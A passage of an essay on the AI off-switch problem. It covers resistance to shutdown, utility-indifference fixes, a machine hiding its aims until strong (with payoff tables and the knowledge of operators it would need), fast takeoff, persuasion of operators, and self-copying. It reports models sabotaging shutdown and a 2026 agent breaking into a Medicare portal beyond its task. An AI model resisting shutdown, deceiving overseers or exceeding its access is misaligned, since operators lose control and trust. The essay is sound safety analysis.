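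Omohundro recalled audiences telling him that the drives he described apply only to evolved systems, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry still holds a version of this view. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), he argues that animals protect themselves because natural selection removed the ones that didn't, and that people wrongly read the same instinct into machines. He thinks AI systems are more like domestic animals, because human designers decide which ones "reproduce" and select for obedience. He concedes that machines left to compete and replicate without supervision could become hard to switch off.

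Natural selection explains why animals try to stay alive, but a machine could also resist being switched off because it reasons that it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The robot in the invented example has no ancestors, and its calculation still favors staying on. The fact that a machine did not evolve therefore doesn't rule out that it would resist.

Boudry also points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. He attributes this to its short-sighted goal, which is confined to one game or even one move. He is right that engines don't resist, but his explanation is incomplete. Even a goal that short would give an engine one move from mate a small reason to stay on for another second. The engine does nothing because it cannot consider the plug or any way to protect it. The example is therefore better evidence for the Utrecht blogger's view than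 for the idea that short goals make machines safe.

Boudry makes the same claim about today's language models, which he calls completely indifferent to being shut down. In 2025, however, Palisade Research reported that several advanced language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. A reader of the Human Progress newsletter cited this finding as a direct contradiction of Boudry's claim. Boudry attributes a similar result to role-play, in which a model continues a story the way its training text suggests.

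### A machine that accepts being stopped

If a machine resists being switched off because of its goal, a machine with a different goal might not resist. Omohundro accepted that the argument does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but he thought them irrelevant to most real systems. Tyler wanted to use goals like these in a real system, by building a superintelligence that does not object when people switch it off.

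Tyler argued for trying on practical grounds. Building a machine that shares all human values looked very difficult to him, and getting a machine to stop looked much easier. He also thought a team that was less fussy about values would probably finish first. People who can stop a misbehaving machine can usually reprogram and restart it, which gives them a crude way to change its goals after seeing the results.

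Tyler's main idea was to change the value of being off. In Omohundro's argument, being off is worth almost nothing, because a robot that is off plays no chess. But Tyler pointed out that the designers choose the utility function, so they can make being off worth as much as the machine would expect to get by staying on. In the invented example, the robot would then credit itself with 100,000 games if its owner switched it off. Doing nothing is now worth 100,000 games (90% of 100,000 plus 10% of 100,000) and locking the door is still worth 99,000, so the robot does not lock the door.

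If the designers credit the robot with fewer than 90,000 games for being off, it will still lock the door. If they credit it with more than 100,000, it gains more from being off than on, so it has a reason to misbehave until its owner switches it off. The credit also has to change as the robot's prospects change, and Tyler did specify that the two values should be equal "at all times". Even then, the robot would only be indifferent to being switched off, so it would not repair a broken switch if the repair took the time of a single game.

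Tyler was replying to *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, a talk that Omohundro gave to the World Transhumanist Association on 19 March 2008, two weeks after Memphis. By Tyler's account, Omohundro discussed machines that are supposed to stop and raised an objection that he credited to Carl Shulman. Such a machine might doubt whether this was the moment to stop, and if stopping by mistake would be a disaster by its own standards, a very small doubt would be enough to keep it running. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the machine gains 1 point by stopping correctly and loses 1,000,000 by stopping wrongly. A doubt of one in 10,000 gives an expected loss of 100 points, which outweighs the possible gain, so it keeps running.

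Tyler called this analysis sloppy, and he was right about the arithmetic. The machine's uncertainty about when to stop matters only because it is multiplied by an enormous loss, and the designers decide how large that loss is. If the utility function values being off as much as being on, the machine loses nothing by stopping at the wrong time, however uncertain it is. But Tyler had also openly assumed from the start that engineers would be able to give a machine any utility function they chose, which is a very large assumption. Many of the people who worried about AI thought the hardest part of the problem was getting a chosen goal into a machine and being sure it was the goal they meant.

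Tyler saw other difficulties, unrelated to doubt. A machine might build other machines or hire people to work for it, and these helpers could carry on with its job after someone switched it off. "Off" is also hard to define. A machine with the goal of taking no action after a certain date might destroy itself to make sure of it, and Tyler mentioned a nuclear bomb as one unfortunate way of doing so. It is also unclear whether the machine should care about what happens after it stops. A machine that does care has a reason to arrange the future in advance, through helpers or otherwise. One that cares about nothing after 2100 may push problems past that date, such as waste that starts leaking in 2101.

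Tyler proposed putting the machine into an inactive state before switching it off, having it treat any machines it builds as parts of itself and call off any contractors, defining in painstaking detail what counts as "off", and stopping it often for inspection. He thought these steps would not remove all the risk but "should be pretty effective". Critics were less confident, because a clever machine that knows roughly when it will stop has plenty of time to start things that will continue without it, and because each remedy adds another definition that the programmers have to get right. Philosophers and engineers are still working on the question. *The shutdown problem*, a paper written well over a decade after Omohundro's, treats it as an engineering puzzle.

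Boudry suggests a simpler fix, in which designers make every goal conditional, so that the machine pursues it only while running and subject to further instructions. They could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the machine's reward to zero. The rule works in the invented example because locking the door is now worth nothing, while doing nothing is worth 90,000 games. It fails when the robot is certain that its owner is about to switch it off. The robot then gets zero whether it accepts or resists, so it should resist if there is any chance of doing so without triggering the penalty. In Memphis, Omohundro had considered a similar fix, which was to make machines feel a kind of nausea at the thought of rewriting their own programs. He expected a capable machine to find a way around the nausea, perhaps by building another machine to make the changes for it.

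Omohundro argued that a machine will protect its goal as well as its power supply. A robot that wants to play chess, for example, will play less of it if someone makes it want to play checkers too. The same robot would resist an engineer who later tried to add a rule about accepting shutdown, so designers should decide on any such rule early. But Omohundro allowed that if the robot's only alternative is certain shutdown, it should agree to spend half its time on checkers, because 50,000 games of chess are better than none. The owner can therefore use the switch as a threat, so long as the robot believes the owner can carry it out.

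## Whether people would notice in time

Threatening to switch a robot off for misbehaving works only if its owner can tell when it has misbehaved. According to the second half of the anticipation reply, a capable machine would make sure the owner couldn't tell. If people switch off machines that misbehave, a machine with a reason to stay on also has a reason to behave well whenever they can see it, until they can no longer stop it.

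In their 2010 statement for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful". They concluded that many designs could look safe at first but still cause human extinction if people developed them to the point of an intelligence explosion.

This is mainly a claim about evidence. Suppose the operators of a new machine think it equally likely to be safe or only pretending to be, and it behaves perfectly for a year. If a pretender would certainly have behaved perfectly too, the odds are still even. If a pretender had a 50% chance of slipping up during the year, the probability that the machine is safe rises to two thirds. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how well an unsafe machine could pretend, which the operators don't know.

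People can examine a machine's program as well as its behaviour. If they had only its behaviour, it would be hard to test a theory on which bad behaviour is a sign of danger but good behaviour is no sign of safety. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about what a machine is trying to do, because code runs on an almost perfectly deterministic chip. But they meant machines designed to allow such guarantees. The operators of any other machine may have little to judge it by except its behaviour.

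### When it pays to wait

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the statement, examined the machine's side of this choice in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that whether a machine attacks people depends on what it expects to get by cooperating, compared with what it expects from a fight it might lose. He thought Omohundro's drives were less threatening in a machine that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it, because such a machine is less likely to win and so has less motive to attack.

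In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 1 to the machine, and failing or being switched off is worth 0. If it acts against its operators now, it has a 5% chance of success, so acting now is worth 0.05. If it waits until it is stronger, its chance rises to 60%, but there is a 50% chance that the operators will switch it off first. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, six times as much as acting now.

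The machine could also give up the idea and permanently do what its operators want. The table's value for complying already accounts for the risk that they switch it off anyway.

| Situation | Act now | Wait | Comply for good | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying gets it very little | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | Behaves well and waits |
| Complying gets it a fair amount | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Behaves well and waits |
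| Complying gets it more than waiting would | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Behaves well and means it |
| Complying gets it very little, and it has a 95% chance of being switched off while it waits | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Acts now |

Compliance is the better choice whenever it is worth more than 0.30. The operators see the same good behaviour in the first three rows, but only the third machine is safe. The second machine is especially easy to misread because it would rather comply than fight today, so someone who compared only those two options would call it peaceful.

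In the last row the operators do find out, because waiting is so risky that the machine makes its attempt early. With these figures, that happens only if the chance of being switched off while it waits is above about 92%. An early attempt would usually fail and expose the machine, but it would succeed one time in twenty, and few owners would want to scrap nearly all their machines to provoke such an attempt.

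Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the risk if people couldn't build reliably safe machines. One was to build machines whose demands are easy to satisfy. Suppose a chess robot could play 100,000 games under its owner, or a billion if it seized the world's computers. If it wants to play as many games as possible, complying gets it only 0.01% of what seizing the computers would, so even a 5% chance of success looks attractive. If it wants 50,000 games and no more, its owner can let it play them all, and it would gain nothing by seizing the computers.

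That works only if the robot believes its owner will let it play. If it puts the chance at one in four, complying is worth 0.25, and even this modest robot would do better to wait. Shulman therefore also suggested that people make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning. If a machine is promised 40% of what it could seize and is 90% confident that the promise will be kept, cooperating is worth 0.36, which is better than waiting.

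Keeping a promise like that to a machine whose goal is a billion games would take a lot of resources. The promise might also stop working. If the operators later upgrade the machine for their own reasons, and its chance of success reaches 60% without it taking any risk, 0.36 is no longer enough. Shulman's point about weak machines is right, but it is reassuring only while the machine stays weak, and a machine that can plan would take that into account.

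### What the machine must know about its operators

None of the probabilities in the example is about chess or electricity. They are nearly all about people, and a machine that wanted to estimate them would have to know:

- that its operators can switch it off, and what behaviour would make them do so
- what they can observe, which might be only its actions or might include the plans in its memory
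- how likely they are to switch it off for some other reason, such as buying a newer model
- whether they intend to give it more power or access, and when
- how quickly they would respond to an open attempt
- whether they keep promises to machines

Hiding its aims takes much more foresight from a robot than locking a door, which only requires it to predict that someone will pull out its plug. To stay hidden, the robot has to predict what that person will conclude from everything it does, and keep this up for as long as it is weak. If it misjudges what its operators can see, it may reveal itself in the first week.

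The operators can also make the machine's calculation harder. They could stage an opportunity, such as a door that seems to be unlocked or a password left in a file, and watch what the machine does with it. The machine has to work out which opportunities are real, and it may know much less than its operators about the building it is in. The operators lose this advantage if the machine comes to understand its situation better than they do, so it matters how long people have to study a machine that still makes mistakes.

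### Hiding and speed

A machine could also escape notice by becoming dangerous quickly. If it went from harmless to unstoppable in an afternoon, it wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Its operators could have a complete log of what it was doing and not read it until it was too late to stop the machine.

Speed and concealment are different abilities, but a machine that improves quickly doesn't have to hide its aims for as long. Suppose the operators have a 1% chance each day of catching a machine that is hiding its aims. The machine has a 93% chance of going undetected for a week, but less than a 3% chance of going undetected for a year. The 50% risk in the earlier example corresponds to about ten weeks. So how much the operators should worry about hidden aims depends partly on how quickly they expect the machine to improve.

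Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position as the claim that a single AI might, in roughly a week, go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world.

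"You can't count on warning, or time to react," Yudkowsky wrote. He compared a self-improving AI to a lump of plutonium in a runaway chain reaction. The plutonium's neutron output can double in a tenth of a second, and it can give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation before they can draw a breath. He pointed out that computers already run much faster than human thought.

He also made a rough estimate of how long an AI would take to improve itself explosively, if it did so at all. He reasoned that it would probably need either fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps or more than 10<sup>19</sup>, because the range between them is not very wide. A 2-gigahertz processor would take under six days to run the smaller number and about 158 years to run the larger. He concluded that the process would take "less than a week or more than a century", and that in the second case some faster AI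 would overtake the slow one.

Yudkowsky rightly called this a "pretty naive version" of his argument. The range he treated as narrow includes a month, a year and a decade, which is how long most engineering projects take. Ignoring human timescales makes sense if the machine does all the work itself. But while people still have to order the hardware, run the experiments and approve the next version, the pace will depend on them, and that is also when they have the best chance of noticing a problem.

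### Hanson's gradual version

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never dominated any industry, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his staff dispersed.

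Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of people who build and use the tools. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with many firms contributing and copying one another. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had failed to take off because they did little to improve the people using them, whereas an AI could rewrite the code that does its thinking. He also doubted that AIs would share their improvements. Programs with different designs can't easily use each other's knowledge, and he noted that AI programmers hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for a new program. An improvement would therefore stay within the AI that made it.

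In Hanson's scenario, AI progress shows up in prices, products and competitors' work, so many people would see it coming. In Yudkowsky's, it happens inside one project, and only the people running that project could notice. They would have to recognise what they were seeing within days, while probably hoping that their machine had just become very good.

But change in Hanson's world could still be fast. As Yudkowsky understood him, the economy might double every month instead of every sixteen years, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after one year. People would certainly notice that growth, but they couldn't tell from it which of a million machines to switch off, or whether any of them was misbehaving. Gradual progress makes a warning more likely, but the warning is less likely to concern a single machine that people could switch off.

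In its 2010 statement, the Singularity Institute was more cautious about speed than Yudkowsky had been. It said that an AI might run into diminishing returns after making the easiest improvements, and that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate. It still expected the rate to be high, partly because spare hardware might be plentiful by the time anyone wrote the software. It warned that an AI might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

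That is much easier to believe than the comparison with plutonium, but it doesn't show that an operator would have too little time to use the switch. Laws and safety research take years, while an operator standing next to the machine needs a few minutes to turn it off. If an AI took eighteen months to become superintelligent, it could easily get there before a legislature acted, but its operator would still have more than 500 days to switch it off. A machine that isn't faster than its operator can't defeat the switch by speed alone and also has to hide.

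Neither man persuaded the other. Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but that there was "just not much there". They debated the question again in person in 2011, and in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take an AI from tiny to world domination within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson thought he probably deserved little credit for the shift, because contrarians usually win such debates.

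### Goertzel's doubts

The AAAI's panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion altogether, but some of the Singularity Institute's critics had been involved in its work. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser. In 2010 many people commented on his blog that they hoped his project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He responded on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

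The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very likely end the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this and had to assemble one from things he had heard and read. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, but wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

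He thought a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself rapidly and enormously, was possible but very unlikely before some AI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual, so he thought people could build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics and abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

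If Goertzel was right, people would get a clear signal while they could still switch the machine off. But his word "obviously" is questionable, because a machine that gains by looking harmless may also gain by looking stupid. His plan depends on early machines showing people what they are really like. An artificial toddler probably would, since it is unlikely to know enough about its operators to deceive them, but a theory based on toddlers might not hold for a machine that does know enough.

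Supporters of the institute also objected that nobody knows where the threshold for a hard takeoff lies. Many toddler-level minds, with a computer's speed and memory, might cross it together. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is again an argument that this could happen, which Goertzel had already granted.

Goertzel also made a point that weakens his own case for early warning. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He meant this as a reason not to wait for a proof of safety. But his plan relies on people watching their machines closely and recognising when something is wrong, which is harder if they can't predict how a properly working machine will behave.

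### Late without any deceit

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel were all arguing about machines that did not exist. A case from 2026 shows that people can be very late to notice what a machine has done, even when it isn't hiding anything and its abilities are not growing explosively.

In June that year, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself. During its assigned research into public spending on medicines, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

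The dates became clearer in November, when a minister gave the Australian parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian time. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
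| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching billions of past test and training runs for actions it had not intended. It found the June incident only because of this search. The agent's actions had been recorded, but nobody had read the record. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the review covered about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of material and cost more than US$500,000 a day, with AI models helping to read it.

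The Australian government did not notice the breach either. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but this did not lead anyone to investigate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would look into why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He also said it was not very sophisticated.

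The reports describe an agent looking for statistics, not trying to deceive its operators, so the case is no evidence that machines will pretend to be benevolent. It also does not refute the switch-off objection, which is about lasting danger, because the known damage was small and the agency could still close the portal three months later. The case does show that a machine can go unnoticed for weeks without any of the knowledge listed above, if it works faster than people read and there are a great many others like it.

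The failure to notice lasted 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew what had happened while the Australians did not. The company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and Kwon told the hearing that it should have informed the people affected much sooner, even with partial information. The email then went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

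## Whether the operator would use the switch

An operator who reads the warning and concludes that something is wrong still has to decide to switch the machine off. According to the persuasion reply, a machine that can talk could convince him that he should leave it running, so it wouldn't have to guard the switch or hide its aims.

The reply came out of arguments about keeping an AI in a box, where it could communicate only with its programmers. In 2002 Yudkowsky argued against boxes on the grounds that "Humans are not secure." He thought that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The people he argued with usually answered that they could just say no.

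### Social skill as a product of the mind

Yudkowsky thought this confidence came partly from a mistake about intelligence. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that when people hear the word, they think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, and conclude that getting your way depends on something else, such as social skills or enthusiasm. He replied that those are abilities of the mind too: "Social skills reside in the brain, not the liver." People who make this mistake imagine a superintelligence as brilliant at chess or abstract mathematics, and overlook that it might also be far better than anyone at predicting and manipulating people.

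He is right that nothing prevents a machine from being persuasive. But a machine with other impressive abilities won't necessarily be persuasive, and Deep Blue wasn't. The argument works for a superintelligence, which has social skills by definition, but is much weaker for less capable machines.

It also leaves open how much persuasion can achieve. There may be operators whom no words would move, just as even the best chess player can't checkmate anyone with a lone king. Yudkowsky would probably answer that we are poor judges of this, because the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. That is a good reason to be unsure whether an operator could hold out, but it does little to show that he couldn't.

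### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky began running role-plays in 2002 to try to settle the question. He played the machine in a private text chat, another person played the guard, and some of the guards agreed to let the machine out.

Yudkowsky played five games in all. He won the first two, then played three more for larger stakes, winning one and losing two, as he reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* The five guards were far from a random sample of humanity. In 2002 his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxes and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while the later guards were mostly curious and had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. Even with a random sample, three successes out of five would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. He also played the machine every time, so the results may depend mostly on him.

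Both players had to keep the conversation secret because Yudkowsky didn't want people to read it and decide that they would never have given in. The worry was sensible, but the secrecy means that outsiders don't know why the guards gave in and can't work out whether a real operator would have done so for the same reason. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games can support little more than MIRI's conclusion that preliminary experiments with boxes "do not inspire confidence".

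Two people who had been certain that nothing could persuade them were wrong, at least about a game in which giving in would harm nobody. Yudkowsky's two losses don't show that a superintelligence would have lost, since he isn't one.

The games were also a poor model of a switch. Under the rules he wrote up after the second game, the guard had to keep talking for an agreed time, normally at least two hours, and couldn't arrange to destroy the machine as soon as it argued for its freedom. A real operator has the advantage of being able to switch the machine off at any time. But the machine also has an easier task than in the games, because it only needs the operator to do nothing for a while longer, rather than to do something he has resolved not to do.

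### A robot that asks to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, researchers in the Netherlands, ran an experiment with an actual switch, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007). Participants played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a mobile face. The researchers warned them in the instructions that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When an experimenter then told them over a walkie-talkie to turn it off, the robot begged them not to.

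All 38 people whose results counted switched the robot off. They took longer if it had given clever advice during the game and had asked politely before doing so. The average delay was 34.5 seconds for a clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds for a stupid, disagreeable one. One of these groups had only eight people and the other eleven, and the delays varied widely within each, so Bartneck and colleagues were right to ask readers to treat the results with great care.

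Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, a German team, later ran a similar experiment with 85 people, nearly all students, and let them choose whether to switch the robot off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018) reports that people were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected.

In both experiments, a person in another room controlled the robot, and a toy with a recorded message could have made the same plea. So a machine doesn't need much intelligence to make some people hesitate to switch it off. But the participants lost nothing by leaving the robots on, and nobody had told them that the robots were dangerous. The Dutch participants all switched the robot off when they were clearly instructed to.

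### The official who would be blamed

An operator may also have his own reasons for leaving a machine on. He may think switching it off would cause too great a loss, which is a separate problem, or he may be thinking about his career.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for a Cambridge handbook, made the argument about careers when discussing ordinary software, such as a bank might use to assess mortgages. They argued that officials already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is to blame, and that a computer with no interests of its own could protect them from blame even better. Even if the designers include an override, an official who uses it will be blamed personally if the result is bad, so he would much rather let the system decide and then blame it.

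Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose an official gets 10 units of blame for shutting down a healthy system but only 1 for leaving a faulty one running, because everybody would then blame the software. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault, his expected blame is 5 units for shutting the system down and 0.5 for leaving it on. He will leave it on until he is about 91% sure that it is faulty.

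The public would want him to act much sooner. If a needless shutdown does them 10 units of harm and a fault left running does them 100, they are better off with the system switched off once the chance of a fault passes about 9%. When the chance is between 9% and 91%, the official leaves the system running even though he has noticed the problem and has a working switch.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried that operators who are answerable only for overruling a computer might be reluctant to do it, but they offered no data. The nearest test comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found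 that pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Being answerable for a whole flight is also different from being answerable only for overruling the computer. An employer could partly address Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry by holding operators equally responsible for leaving a faulty system on.

### Trusting the computer over the evidence

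People can also fail to act because they believe the computer. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the automation's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Commission errors matter more here, because in an omission error the operator doesn't notice the problem at all.

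Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and the others had only the flight instruments. The volunteers without the aid responded far more reliably. According to *Automation*, a report on the research, both groups faced the same events, so the missed events were due to having the aid rather than to general complacency. The aid made people slightly better at handling the events it got right, which helps explain why anyone would keep using it.

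Medical studies have since measured how often people accept wrong advice from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. On those twelve, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was correct. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with 120 medical students, participants accepted between 52% and 66% of false alerts, depending on task difficulty and interruptions.

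People don't follow advice blindly, however. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a laboratory task in which participants took an aid's advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they caught some of its mistakes. Alberdi et al. (2009) also warned that the term "over-reliance" can be misleading, because such errors have several causes and training doesn't address all of them. Trusting a system that is usually right is often reasonable, even though it occasionally goes badly wrong.

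These aids had no goals and no representation of their users, so they weren't trying to influence anybody, and some of the "AI" advice didn't come from an AI. An operator might therefore see smoke, look at a display that reads "all systems normal", and wait. But the experiments tested whether people take a computer's advice on flying, mammograms or prescriptions. No participant had to decide whether to switch the adviser off, and a person who suspects the adviser itself may trust it much less.

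### How persuasive machines had become by 2026

Yudkowsky had to play the machine himself in 2002 because no program could hold that kind of conversation. By 2026 researchers could test actual AI systems. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Many of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford.

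In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had money at stake. The best debaters, some of them world champions, had also chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

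| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 50 words a message and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did.

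The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

Yudkowsky was right that machines could be better persuaders than people, and they became so before anyone had built a superintelligence. But he had contrasted persuasion with book learning, and the AI's advantage seems to have come largely from its ability to supply many facts, or apparent facts.

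In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect from either the AI or the humans on a new decision about donating.

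### An operator who expects an argument

These results make the persuasion reply much more believable than the box games did, but an operator with a switch is in a different position from the people in the experiments. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to reach any particular answer. They lost nothing by changing their opinion and at most £1 by donating. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine, let alone that the machine had a reason to mislead them. The AI was persuasive because the researchers had instructed it to be, so the experiments are evidence of ability but not of whether a machine would try to persuade its operator unprompted.

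A machine with today's powers of persuasion would be most likely to talk an operator out of switching it off when the evidence is doubtful, as early signs of a fault often are. Suppose an operator switches a machine off if his support for doing so is above 50 out of 100. If he starts at 95, a 13-point shift takes him to 82 and he still switches it off. If the evidence is murky and he starts at 55, the same shift takes him to 42 and he leaves the machine on. Some people in the experiments moved much further than the average. Of those who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

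Some of the operator's advantages may be smaller than they look. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge helped only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that crews of two did no better than people working alone. This suggests that a warning might help an operator reject a machine's bad advice, but would do less for one who is waiting for the machine to report its own fault.

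The operator's best protection is that he doesn't have to argue with the machine. His organisation can decide in advance which signs call for a shutdown, and tell him to act on them without consulting it. If he needs to question the machine to find out what went wrong, he can make it answer slowly and briefly. On the 2026 figures, it would still be about as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion, so it would be better to switch it off first and study the records afterwards.

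The number of people who can use the switch also matters. Yudkowsky suggested playing the box game against a committee of guards but said he didn't have the time. Suppose that three people are responsible for a machine, and that it has a 50% chance of talking each of them out of a shutdown. If any one of them can switch it off alone, it has to persuade all three, and its chance of staying on is 12.5%. If all three have to agree to the shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is 87.5%. The real figures would be closer together, because an argument that works on one engineer will often work on her colleagues. But letting any one person switch the machine off also makes a needless shutdown more likely, and an organisation that punishes needless shutdowns will be tempted to require all three to agree.

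## Whether the switch reaches every copy

Even if any engineer can use the switch, it stops only the machine whose power it cuts. One reply to the objection is that this may not be enough, because a program can run on many computers at once. Omohundro told his audience in Memphis that the chess robot would "try to break into other machines and copy itself". More copies can play more chess, and some will still be running after the owner unplugs the first.

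Omohundro said only that the robot would try. His argument about goals supports nothing stronger, and he didn't explain how the robot would succeed. It would have to do four things before its owner reached the plug:

1. get into a computer that belongs to somebody else
2. send its program there, which is hard if the program is very large
3. run the program on whatever hardware it finds
4. stay there without anybody finding and deleting it

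A copy of the robot on an office computer would also have no arm to move the pieces, so it could play only on a screen. Whether those games count depends on how the programmers defined the goal.

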